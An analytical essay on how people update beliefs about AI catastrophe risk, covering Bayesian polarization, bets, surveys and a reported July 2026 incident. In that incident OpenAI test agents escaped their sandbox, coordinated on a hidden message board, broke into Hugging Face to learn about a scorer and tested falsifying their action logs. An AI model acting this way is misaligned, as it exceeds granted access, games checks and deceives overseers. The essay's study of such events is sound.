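Evidence moves two people in the same direction if they agree on its likelihood ratio. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) shows that they can move in opposite directions if they hold different background beliefs that affect what the evidence means. One person's likelihood ratio can then be above 1 while the other's is below it, so the same evidence raises one person's odds and lowers the other's. Jern and colleagues concluded that an experiment can't show that polarization is irrational without checking what else the participants believed. That doesn't clear any particular person of bias, since someone can nearly always find a background belief that would excuse them.

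The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a different explanation in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People tend to look harder at unwelcome evidence, which turns up real flaws and alternative explanations, and it's reasonable to discount a study after finding a real flaw in it. Suppose each side of a question has ten studies, five of them flawed, and each sound study has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of its side. Someone who checks only the unwelcome studies will throw out five of them and count all ten on their own side as sound. The five extra studies multiply their odds by 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6. An opponent who does the reverse moves just as far the other way, so the ratio between their odds grows by a factor of about 58.

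Each is right about every flaw they found, but they also know they checked only one pile. If they allowed for a 50% chance of a flaw in each study they didn't check, nearly all of the 7.6 would disappear. Kelly's explanation therefore excuses only people who don't realize how one-sided their checking has been. Experts on AI risk could hardly claim not to realize this, because their opponents keep telling them.

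Kevin Dorst goes further in *Rational Polarization* (2023), which examines ambiguous evidence, where even a careful person can't be sure how to respond. In one of his experiments, people had a few seconds to judge whether some letters and blanks could be completed to make a word. Anyone who finds a word knows the answer, but someone who doesn't may still have a justified hunch that there is one, and can't tell how much the failure to find it shows. Suppose a fair coin decides whether there is a word, and people's average confidence that there is one is 80% when there is and 40% when there isn't. Their confidence then averages 60% overall, although the true chance was 50%. Their answers are still more accurate than always answering 50% would have been.

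Searching a study for flaws works the same way, so people who search different studies can expect to move apart even if each search makes them more accurate. This breaks the rule that nobody can expect their own estimate to rise. The rule assumes that people always know what their evidence supports, which Dorst denies. Philosophers who think fully rational people would always know this can call the result a human limitation.

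### One report, two directions

The same evidence can move two people's risk estimates in opposite directions even if they disagree only about what happens after a failure. Suppose both think there is a 40% chance that advanced AI systems share a dangerous flaw, and a 50% chance that such a flaw would cause a visible failure while people can still act. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if there is no flaw, 2% if somebody repairs the flaw, and 50% if nobody does. They disagree only about whether a visible failure leads to a repair.

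| | Doubts repairs | Trusts repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visible failure leads to a repair | 10% | 95% |
| Risk before any news | 19.6% | 11.5% |
| Risk after a report of a visible failure | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Risk if no failure ever appears | 13.25% | 13.25% |

Both people learn from the report that the flaw exists. The one who doubts repairs now puts the risk at 10% × 2% + 90% × 50%, or 45.2%, more than triple their earlier estimate. The one who trusts repairs now puts it at 95% × 2% + 5% × 50%, or 4.4%. That estimate has fallen by almost two thirds because the worst case was a flaw that nobody noticed. Someone who put the chance of a repair at about 77% would not change their estimate.

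If no failure had appeared, the two would have agreed exactly. They would also agree if they later learned whether the repair had worked, since both would then move to the same figure, either 2% or 50%. Real cases are more complicated, partly because one visible failure may be a sign of others. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests there may well have been other major incidents that the public did not yet know about. Someone who suspects this will be less comforted by one successful repair.

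### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

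Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had never switched this check on. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer, and their written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside their task. They also researched ways of falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the check, and about 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained small tests of this.

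OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a broadly similar account and calls the incident a "warning shot". The company had run the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It found that training had reinforced some kinds of cheating. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents refused to take part.

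Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI models they considered unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the questions that matter most to the dispute about catastrophe. They did not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Rival readings of the break-in

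Many concerned people saw the break-in as a demonstration of what they had predicted. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still did not know how to prevent one. The details fit the theory of instrumental convergence fairly well, since some agents stopped their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. But they did all this to pass a test. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, took small comfort that the system had not set its own high-level goals or tried to take control of the world, although he expected more incidents of the same kind.

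Others saw a security failure that ordinary competence could have prevented and that OpenAI has since fixed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer interviewed in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, blamed the company for sidelining basic engineering practices. She thought talk of autonomous models helped it avoid responsibility. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company paused some training while it strengthened its defenses, and it now requires such monitoring whenever its most capable models can use tools during training or testing.

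"Caught" overstates OpenAI's response, though. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed the message-board activity in late May. In early July, the security staff rebuilt the affected system without realizing how agents had been using it, and the agents had a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In the worked example's terms, the first repair failed, which should somewhat lower anyone's confidence in repairs. The later repairs are much more thorough, but it's too early to say whether they will work.

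A more dismissive reading is that the break-in was a product of the test conditions. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue*, argued that the tested system was built to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and that OpenAI had simply been careless. Alan Woodward, quoted in Scientific American, also denied that the agent had been "running amok". Newport wrote on July 27, a month before the investigators reported, and described a single system with an odd plan to steal the answers. The investigators found hundreds of agents cooperating against explicit instructions, which the test conditions explain less well. Similar message boards had also appeared during training since May, so this one test can't have been the whole cause.

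OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Skeptics can take this as evidence that ordinary safeguards work. People who are more worried can answer that the safeguards restrain a model but don't change what it would do without them, and that a more capable model might get around them.

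People also disagree about how far to trust a company that describes its own product as dangerously powerful. Lawfare published an argument that the breach was real but that OpenAI had turned it to its advantage. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, thought the pause in training was evidence against marketing hype, since a pause costs the company money. The outside investigation is better evidence than either argument, because people from other organizations had access to the agents' messages and records, even though AI models did most of the reading.

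### Who changed their minds

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, became much more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had been wrong about. She had pictured a few agents escaping separately and trying to steal answers. She had not expected so many agents, so much communication, a plan aimed at the scorer, agents giving up their own chances of success to help the group, or serious attempts to falsify records. She felt that, in terms of the agents' behavior, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected agents to gain the ability to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, probably within six months.

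Some people with less direct knowledge also changed their views. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an AI safety organization who had put the risk at 5% to 15% by feel. After the incident, the writer saw serious loss of control as the default path, though one that society would probably leave. The post says that much of this was already obvious to others, and that the vividness of the event removed an emotional buffer. The change may be an overreaction to a striking story, or a late correction of an earlier underreaction. *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months*, by a programmer, cites both the incident and the unexpected progress of AI coding as reasons for greater alarm, so we can't attribute the whole change to the break-in.

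Newport saw nothing fundamentally surprising or scary in the break-in. Astral Codex Ten's Alexander did not change his view either, because he regarded the event as entirely predictable, and he found it hard to understand anyone who had changed their mind over it. He also criticized the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from the limited damage. He wrote that a mild cough is no reason to think an early cancer isn't serious. The comparison works only for dangers already known to grow. Alexander thinks AI is one of them, but a skeptic who doubts that would find the limited damage more informative.

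A few estimates fell. In the comments under an essay by Pueyo, one person reported going from about 10% to 8% because of *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from employees of AI companies, but added that the estimate would rise again if the letter led to nothing. Another commenter said that theirs had risen because escape was the first step of a two-step scenario. Alexander reports that the same letter made Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a few percentage points more hopeful about survival. Someone can therefore treat the break-in as bad news and still end up less worried if it makes people act. This is close to the worked example, except that the repair is political.

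All of these people chose to write about their reactions, so their accounts don't show how experts in general responded. Two surveys give a baseline for measuring a wider response, but neither has a published follow-up on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on catastrophe closed on June 10, and its next round was about the benefits of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults that ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach.

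### Checking for bias

The best check is a record, made before the event, of how someone expected to react. Suppose a skeptic wrote in June that an unauthorized attack on an outside company during a test would double their estimate of the risk. If they dismissed such an attack in August because it happened during a test, they would have to explain what they had learned since June that changed their mind. They might have a good answer, such as the number of impossible tasks. Without the earlier record, nobody can tell whether they had that reason before the attack or came up with it afterward. The participants in the 2023 collaboration did record how they expected to react to some related events, but no one appears to have asked them again.

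A similar check applies to people who say they saw the event coming. Suppose a concerned person put the risk at 20%, gave the event a 95% chance, and raised their estimate only to 20.8% when it happened. That is consistent only if they would have dropped to about 5% had no such event occurred. If years without one would have left their estimate at 20%, the event should not have changed it, and they can't count the event as support for their view.

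People who left no record can use a partial substitute that Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found in 1984. They asked students to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This largely removed the bias in the ratings, while asking students to be fair did not. In the July case, the opposite result would have been that the agents with impossible tasks stopped and reported the problem. Someone who dismisses the break-in as a product of artificial conditions should ask whether they would have dismissed that good behavior too, and someone alarmed by the break-in should ask whether they would have given the good behavior any weight. The alarmed person could reasonably give it less weight than the break-in, since a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test, but giving it none would be hard to justify.

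## Whether either side could be shown to be wrong

A prediction recorded in advance can show that a view is wrong only if the view rules something out, and each camp accuses the other of ruling out nothing. Critics of the concerned camp say it treats good behavior by AI as deception or as irrelevant, so only humanity's survival could count against its view. Skeptics are accused of dismissing any task once thought beyond AI as unimportant when a machine does it, and of dismissing every harm as the wrong kind.

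### The charge against the concerned

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest case against the concerned camp in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI meant to take over people's work, so they would lose money if governments halted AI development.

Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that training can't reliably give an AI the preferences its developers want. They think a theory about training should have testable consequences for the systems people train today, and they call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for proof that a murderous superintelligence already exists. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and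 Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence, because developers trained it to be friendly and many different goals could produce the same behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

The cookie comparison shows that possible malice isn't evidence of malice. But we trust the coworker because we have long experience with people who could have done harm and didn't, and nobody has such experience with AI strong enough to take power. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a critic's annotated copy of the essay, adds that AIs that don't know they could escape or take over may not try. If so, both camps should expect few AI plots so far.

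Bayes' rule shows that "unfalsifiable" is too strong. Suppose someone thinks a dangerous model would misbehave in 30% of tests and a safe one in 10%. Misbehavior then favors danger by a factor of 3, and good behavior has to favor safety by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. If bad behavior is evidence of danger, good behavior must be some evidence of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly do treat bad behavior as evidence. Their online appendix lists six kinds, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes more. They can therefore argue that good behavior is only weak evidence of safety, but they have to give it some weight.

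A more defensible complaint is that the book's claim is stated too confidently. A claim that is hard to check may still be true, but near certainty requires a lot of evidence, and the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is unqualified.

### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky has long argued that people can predict where a process will end without predicting the steps. His essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives two examples. Someone who can't guess any of Garry Kasparov's chess moves can still predict that he will beat a weaker player. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can't predict each turn but can predict where the car will end up, because the visitor knows that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

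Physics has similar cases. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, the chance that it has decayed after *t* minutes is

1 − 2<sup>−*t*</sup>

Nobody can say when it will decay, yet the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion.

Endpoint forecasts are therefore possible, but in each of these cases the confidence comes from a record of past results. Kasparov had won many games, and physicists had watched many atoms decay. The theory of decay also predicts intermediate stages, such as half the atoms in a large sample decaying within one minute. With AI, the conditions that make the airport forecast safe are in dispute. A skeptic can deny that an advanced AI will have a goal that people stand in the way of, or that it will be able to achieve one if people resist.

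It is also fair to ask what the concerned camp predicted about the period before AGI. In a 2021 conversation, Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky whether he had made any advance predictions, around 2008 to 2015, about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any and said that his view of the future seldom produced them. He also worried that explaining a correct theory of how to build AGI would help people build it. That may be a good reason not to explain the theory, but it leaves everyone else unable to check it. He did give some expectations later in the conversation.

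| Yudkowsky's expectation in 2021 | What has happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will have little effect on economic output until it can bypass the human economy | Right so far |
| Enlarging GPT-3's design and training data won't be enough for human-level ability | Unclear, because developers also changed how they train models |
| AIs that converse like people and could run companies won't stay poor at science for long | Right so far, if four years from ChatGPT to major mathematical proofs isn't "long" |

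None of these has clearly failed. But they are about ability and economics, and a skeptic could have made all three.

Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts did worse. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted near-term extinction from nanotechnology and thought his own team could build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked, and others have collected successes. One reply in freedomandutility's (2024) forum thread, *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed*, gave the prediction that people would choose to let AI "out of the box" by connecting it to the outside world themselves. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) used an AI model to assess documents from before 2015. The model rated Yudkowsky both the most wrong and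 the most prescient of the group, but it had the benefit of hindsight, and old texts often leave room for interpretation. In 2007 the organization now called MIRI suggested that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it gave no date, so no delay could have counted against the suggestion.

Other concerned forecasters have been much more specific. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the path to superhuman AI step by step. A year later FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had studied the project's models and expected slower progress, wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The forecasters who wrote the scenario had moved toward slower forecasts during 2025, and two of them moved back in early 2026. *AI 2027* shows that a concerned view can produce forecasts that others can check.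 Its success so far has been in predicting the speed of progress, though, and its claims about what AI will do with its power are about later events.

### The charge against the skeptics

Some skeptics have also predicted what AI would be unable to do by a given date, and several of these predictions failed quickly. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his fall 2022 midterm in labor economics, and it earned a D. In *AI Bet*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn As on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which was an A and would have placed fourth in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He did not concede,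 because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck.

Barnett had lost a similar bet. In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet at even odds that at most one of seven milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included a 90% score on a test of competition mathematics, an olympiad gold medal and a robot that could reliably load and unload a dishwasher. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. So two of the three people who now fault Yudkowsky for failing to foresee language models had underestimated them too. But they had written down clear terms, and both conceded years early instead of changing those terms.

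Skeptical forecasts have sometimes been right. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. The date passed without such a system. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had already challenged Musk over AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

Someone can honestly decide that a task never mattered. A test is meant to indicate a broader ability, and if a machine passes without having that ability, the test was a poor one. But the decision is suspicious if the person makes it only after the machine has passed.

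The charge about harm is harder to answer. LeCun once said fears of AI resisting people's control would be relevant only "in a fantasy world". Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* contrasts this with research from six years later in which models deceived people and avoided shutdown. People then argued about whether such behavior would do any harm. Barnett and colleagues accept that the six kinds of behavior in Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix are generally harmful, but call them rare and "distinctly human, not alien".

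Skeptics can reply that a failed forecast about what AI can do doesn't refute a view about its risk. The strength of this reply depends on why their risk estimate was low. Suppose two people both put the risk at 0.1%, then learn that powerful AI is certain to arrive.

| | Chance of powerful AI | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted AI's power | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
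| Doubted its danger | 90% | 0.11% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The reply works for skeptics who doubted that AI would be dangerous, as most of those in the 2023 collaboration did, but skeptics who doubted that it would become powerful should raise their estimates twentyfold or explain what else they have learned. Caplan is harder to place. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he grants that AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it could cause extinction. If his confidence comes from the base rates that misled him about his exam, it should have fallen.

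### Popper, Duhem and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must forbid some possible observation, and that scientists should reject it if they see what it forbids. The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions:

theory + auxiliary assumptions → prediction

If a prediction fails, at least one of the premises behind it is false, but logic alone can't establish which. In the 1840s, Uranus was departing from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the calculated position. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

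Applied strictly, Popper's rule would have required astronomers to reject Newton's theory shortly before it led them to Neptune. Imre Lakatos, who had worked with Popper, suggested asking whether a change made to save a theory also predicts something new, and whether that prediction comes true. Neptune met both conditions, but Vulcan met only the first, because astronomers never found it. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its changes keep meeting both conditions and degenerating if they only explain away failures, though he allowed that a degenerating one could recover. Both camps have changed their auxiliary assumptions about AI, and Lakatos's test can be applied to those changes.

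**Self-improvement (concerned).** In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI to become powerful by rewriting itself, but deep learning became powerful through more computing power. In another 2021 conversation, reported in Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said his argument had been about what happens once an AI is already capable, and that a different route to capability had come first. Ngo replied that the argument had also needed the unstated premise that nothing else would make it much less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. The revised view predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI can do AI research. AI's growing role in writing its successors' software fits this prediction, but so far it fits Christiano's more gradual view just as well, so it is only weak support for the revised view.

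**Good behavior in tests (concerned).** Concerned researchers explained friendly chatbots by supposing that a model may behave well because it has learned what its operators want to see. This predicts that models will come to recognize tests and behave better in them than elsewhere. Yudkowsky described a version of the idea in 2021, and the later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports it. By Lakatos's standard this was a good change, though it doesn't show that the motives behind the good behavior are lethal.

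**Benchmarks and the economy (skeptical).** Before conceding his 2022 bet, Barnett wrote that there was "a huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. That implied AI could pass his milestones while economic life went on much as before, and so far this has happened. This prediction was also new and successful, but Yudkowsky had expected the same for different reasons, so we can't use it to decide which of them is right about catastrophe.

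The skeptics' claim that AI misbehaves in human ways rules out very little. People stage coups and start wars, so an AI that seized power would fit the claim too. Some newer behavior is also hard to describe as human. MIRI reports that several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins in 2026 because OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality happened to favor mentions of such creatures. This fits better with Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that training produces odd preferences nobody intended. But OpenAI did trace the cause, as people who trust ordinary engineering would expect. Misbehavior was not rare in the July incident, where more than half of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

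The essay by Barnett and colleagues has held up better on which failures to expect than on why they are nothing to fear. In November 2025 it listed reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to earn a high score, among the most plausible future risks. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a test was scored.

### Bets on things people will live to see

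A bet makes two people agree on wording in advance and leaves a public record. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, list ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-caliber discoveries. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if AI's chance of success is above 91%.

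Marcus and Brundage say four of the ten tasks in their bet push the limits of the most proficient people: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making scientific discoveries, and converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI can't complete eight tasks without doing at least two of these. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. AI's mathematical results since then have made the discoveries and the proofs look far more attainable. The bet's result won't show who is right about catastrophe, because Marcus also worries about rapid progress without better alignment.

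*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a larger wager, agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. At those odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and they include only humans in the population.

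Either side could collect on this bet, but neither outcome would settle the dispute about risk. Very fast growth would not settle it because participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about whether such growth would be good or bad news. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until a catastrophe, so ordinary growth in 2033 would not count against him. The bet described in Caplan, *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, helps even less, because Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044, whether for better or worse.

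### Why bets on extinction can't pay out

Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect if they win, so the skeptic usually pays first. In 2017, Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). In 2026, Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in a similar bet, and Colbourn will owe him $500 on the same date if Caplan wins.

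This turns the bet into a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. If *r* is the yearly interest rate after inflation on an ordinary loan and *T* is the number of years, the borrower breaks even when the chance *p* of extinction satisfies

(1 − *p*) × 200 = 100 × (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>

With ordinary interest at 2%, Yudkowsky needed about a 35% chance of extinction over 13 years to break even. Colbourn, with less than four years to go, needs about 46%. But this calculation assumes that the borrower would have to repay an ordinary loan whatever happens, and extinction would cancel that debt too. Yudkowsky's terms amount to about 5.5% interest a year and Colbourn's to at least 19%, so anyone who can borrow from a bank at 2% should prefer the bank, however sure they are of doom. Accepting such a bet is therefore mostly a public gesture, and the stakes are not evidence of what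 either person believes.

Caplan argues that people who expected the end of the world would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. That is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but a person who puts the risk at 20% this century will probably have to repay the money. People might also want money early for reasons other than pleasure. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet between Colbourn and Vasco Grilo. Colbourn planned to give the €10,000 to PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development, because he thought the money would do much more good in 2024 than nearly twice as much would at the end of 2027. Few skeptics have been eager to bet either. Colbourn had publicly offered up to $250,000 on similar terms for nearly a year and found one taker, for about $30.

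Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought it about 90% likely to bring doom. Survival to 2030 would be substantial evidence against a forecast like Colbourn's, but not against the forecasts of most people concerned about AI. Someone who gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, with only 2 percentage points of that before 2030, would lower their estimate to 18.4% (18/98) after surviving to 2030. Bets on extinction can be settled only if people survive, so skeptics will win every settled bet, whatever the risk was.

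## Professional ties, funding and group membership

People who forecast human extinction cannot be rewarded for being right, and most will not live to see whether their forecasts for 2100 were wrong. They receive jobs, grants and their colleagues' approval much sooner. These rewards could keep the two camps in disagreement even if neither learned anything new about AI.

### Selection, incentive and trust

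Selection means that people join a field because they already hold the view common in it. Suppose 10% of young researchers think AI could be catastrophic, and they are ten times as likely as the others to take a job in AI safety. About 53% of the people in those jobs will then hold that view, even though nobody has changed their mind. Incentive means that pay, grants, equity or reputation influence what people say or believe. Trust means that people move toward the opinions of colleagues they respect. Participants in the 2023 collaboration expected to do this, since the best crux for each side was the opinion of its own peers.

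These explanations all predict that safety researchers will be more worried than other people, so a single survey can't distinguish them, but following the same people over time could.

| | When the view appears | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Before the person enters the field | Nothing about the job, so it survives leaving |
| Incentive | After the person gains a stake | Losing the stake, or answering in private |
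| Trust | After contact with colleagues | New colleagues, or old ones changing their minds |

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds alternatives to language models, so he now gains if language models turn out to be a dead end. But he was already arguing in 2022 that they were, so the company can't be the original reason for his view. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. His job seems to have limited what he said more than what he believed.

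People may also study a subject, become worried by what they learn, and then join the field. In a survey this would look just like selection, but it would be a good reason to listen to them.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. About 10% of the 1,090 people who received the emailed invitation responded. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the study.

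Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average answers to five of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
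| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field found two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a controllable tool, and people who lean toward this view tend to want AGI sooner. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own. The answers in each cluster tend to go together, but this doesn't show that experts fall into two separate groups, because a single scale from calm to worried, with most people near the middle, would produce similar correlations. At least about a fifth must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% agreed) and that such risks are overstated (43% agreed).

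Many respondents knew little about AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

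Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. The survey only weakly supports this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers alone could also produce much of the correlation. Their nine published averages are all consistent with a group of only seven people, about 8% of those who gave their occupation. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference among the others, the overall correlation would still be roughly −0.17.

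The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but Field couldn't establish from the data that any reading had an effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people got past this stage. The 2023 collaboration was a much stronger test of whether familiarity raises concern, since its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views. Unfamiliarity may explain why some machine learning researchers aren't worried, but it can't explain the views of those skeptics.

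### Ties to effective altruism in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament is the best-known comparison of experts with superforecasters. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger calls its experts a convenience sample. The organizers wrote to laboratories and think tanks, asked their contacts to pass the invitation on, and chose from about 500 applicants. Karger accepts the criticism that the experts had closer links to effective altruism, and were perhaps younger, than most readers would expect.

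The experts were more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42% compared with 9%). They were also more likely to have spent over 200 hours in the previous year on causes related to existential risk (44% compared with 11%).

The attendance figures allow a rough estimate of how much these ties could matter. Suppose that people who had attended a meetup gave an average estimate *a*, that everyone else gave *b*, and that being an expert made no other difference. The ratio of the experts' average to the superforecasters' would be

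(0.42*a* + 0.58*b*) / (0.09*a* + 0.91*b*)

| Estimates of attendees compared with others | Resulting ratio of experts to superforecasters |
|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 1.3 |
| 5 times as high | 2.0 |
| 10 times as high | 2.6 |
| No limit | 4.7 |

The experts' median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 2.2 times the superforecasters', so a fivefold difference between attendees and others could account for nearly all of that gap. For extinction from any cause, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. The same fivefold difference would explain a little over a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale, and even an arbitrarily large difference would not explain all of it. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages, while the tournament reported medians. It also can't show whether the movement made people worried or attracted people who already were.

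The AI specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, though the two groups were much closer on nuclear catastrophes short of extinction. The AI specialists' greater worry about extinction may therefore have less to do with AI's funders and companies than with who becomes a specialist or what specialists know. However, there were only 12 nuclear specialists, and the organizers had recruited them in much the same way as the AI specialists.

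Some participants may also have trusted other people's estimates. One biology expert, having little to add on the AI questions, later recalled going along with everyone else's predictions. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others saw a published estimate of 10% as the "doomer" position and did not want to go above it. If so, social pressure lowered some estimates. But Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were, so anyone who deferred to that imagined consensus would have given too high an estimate.

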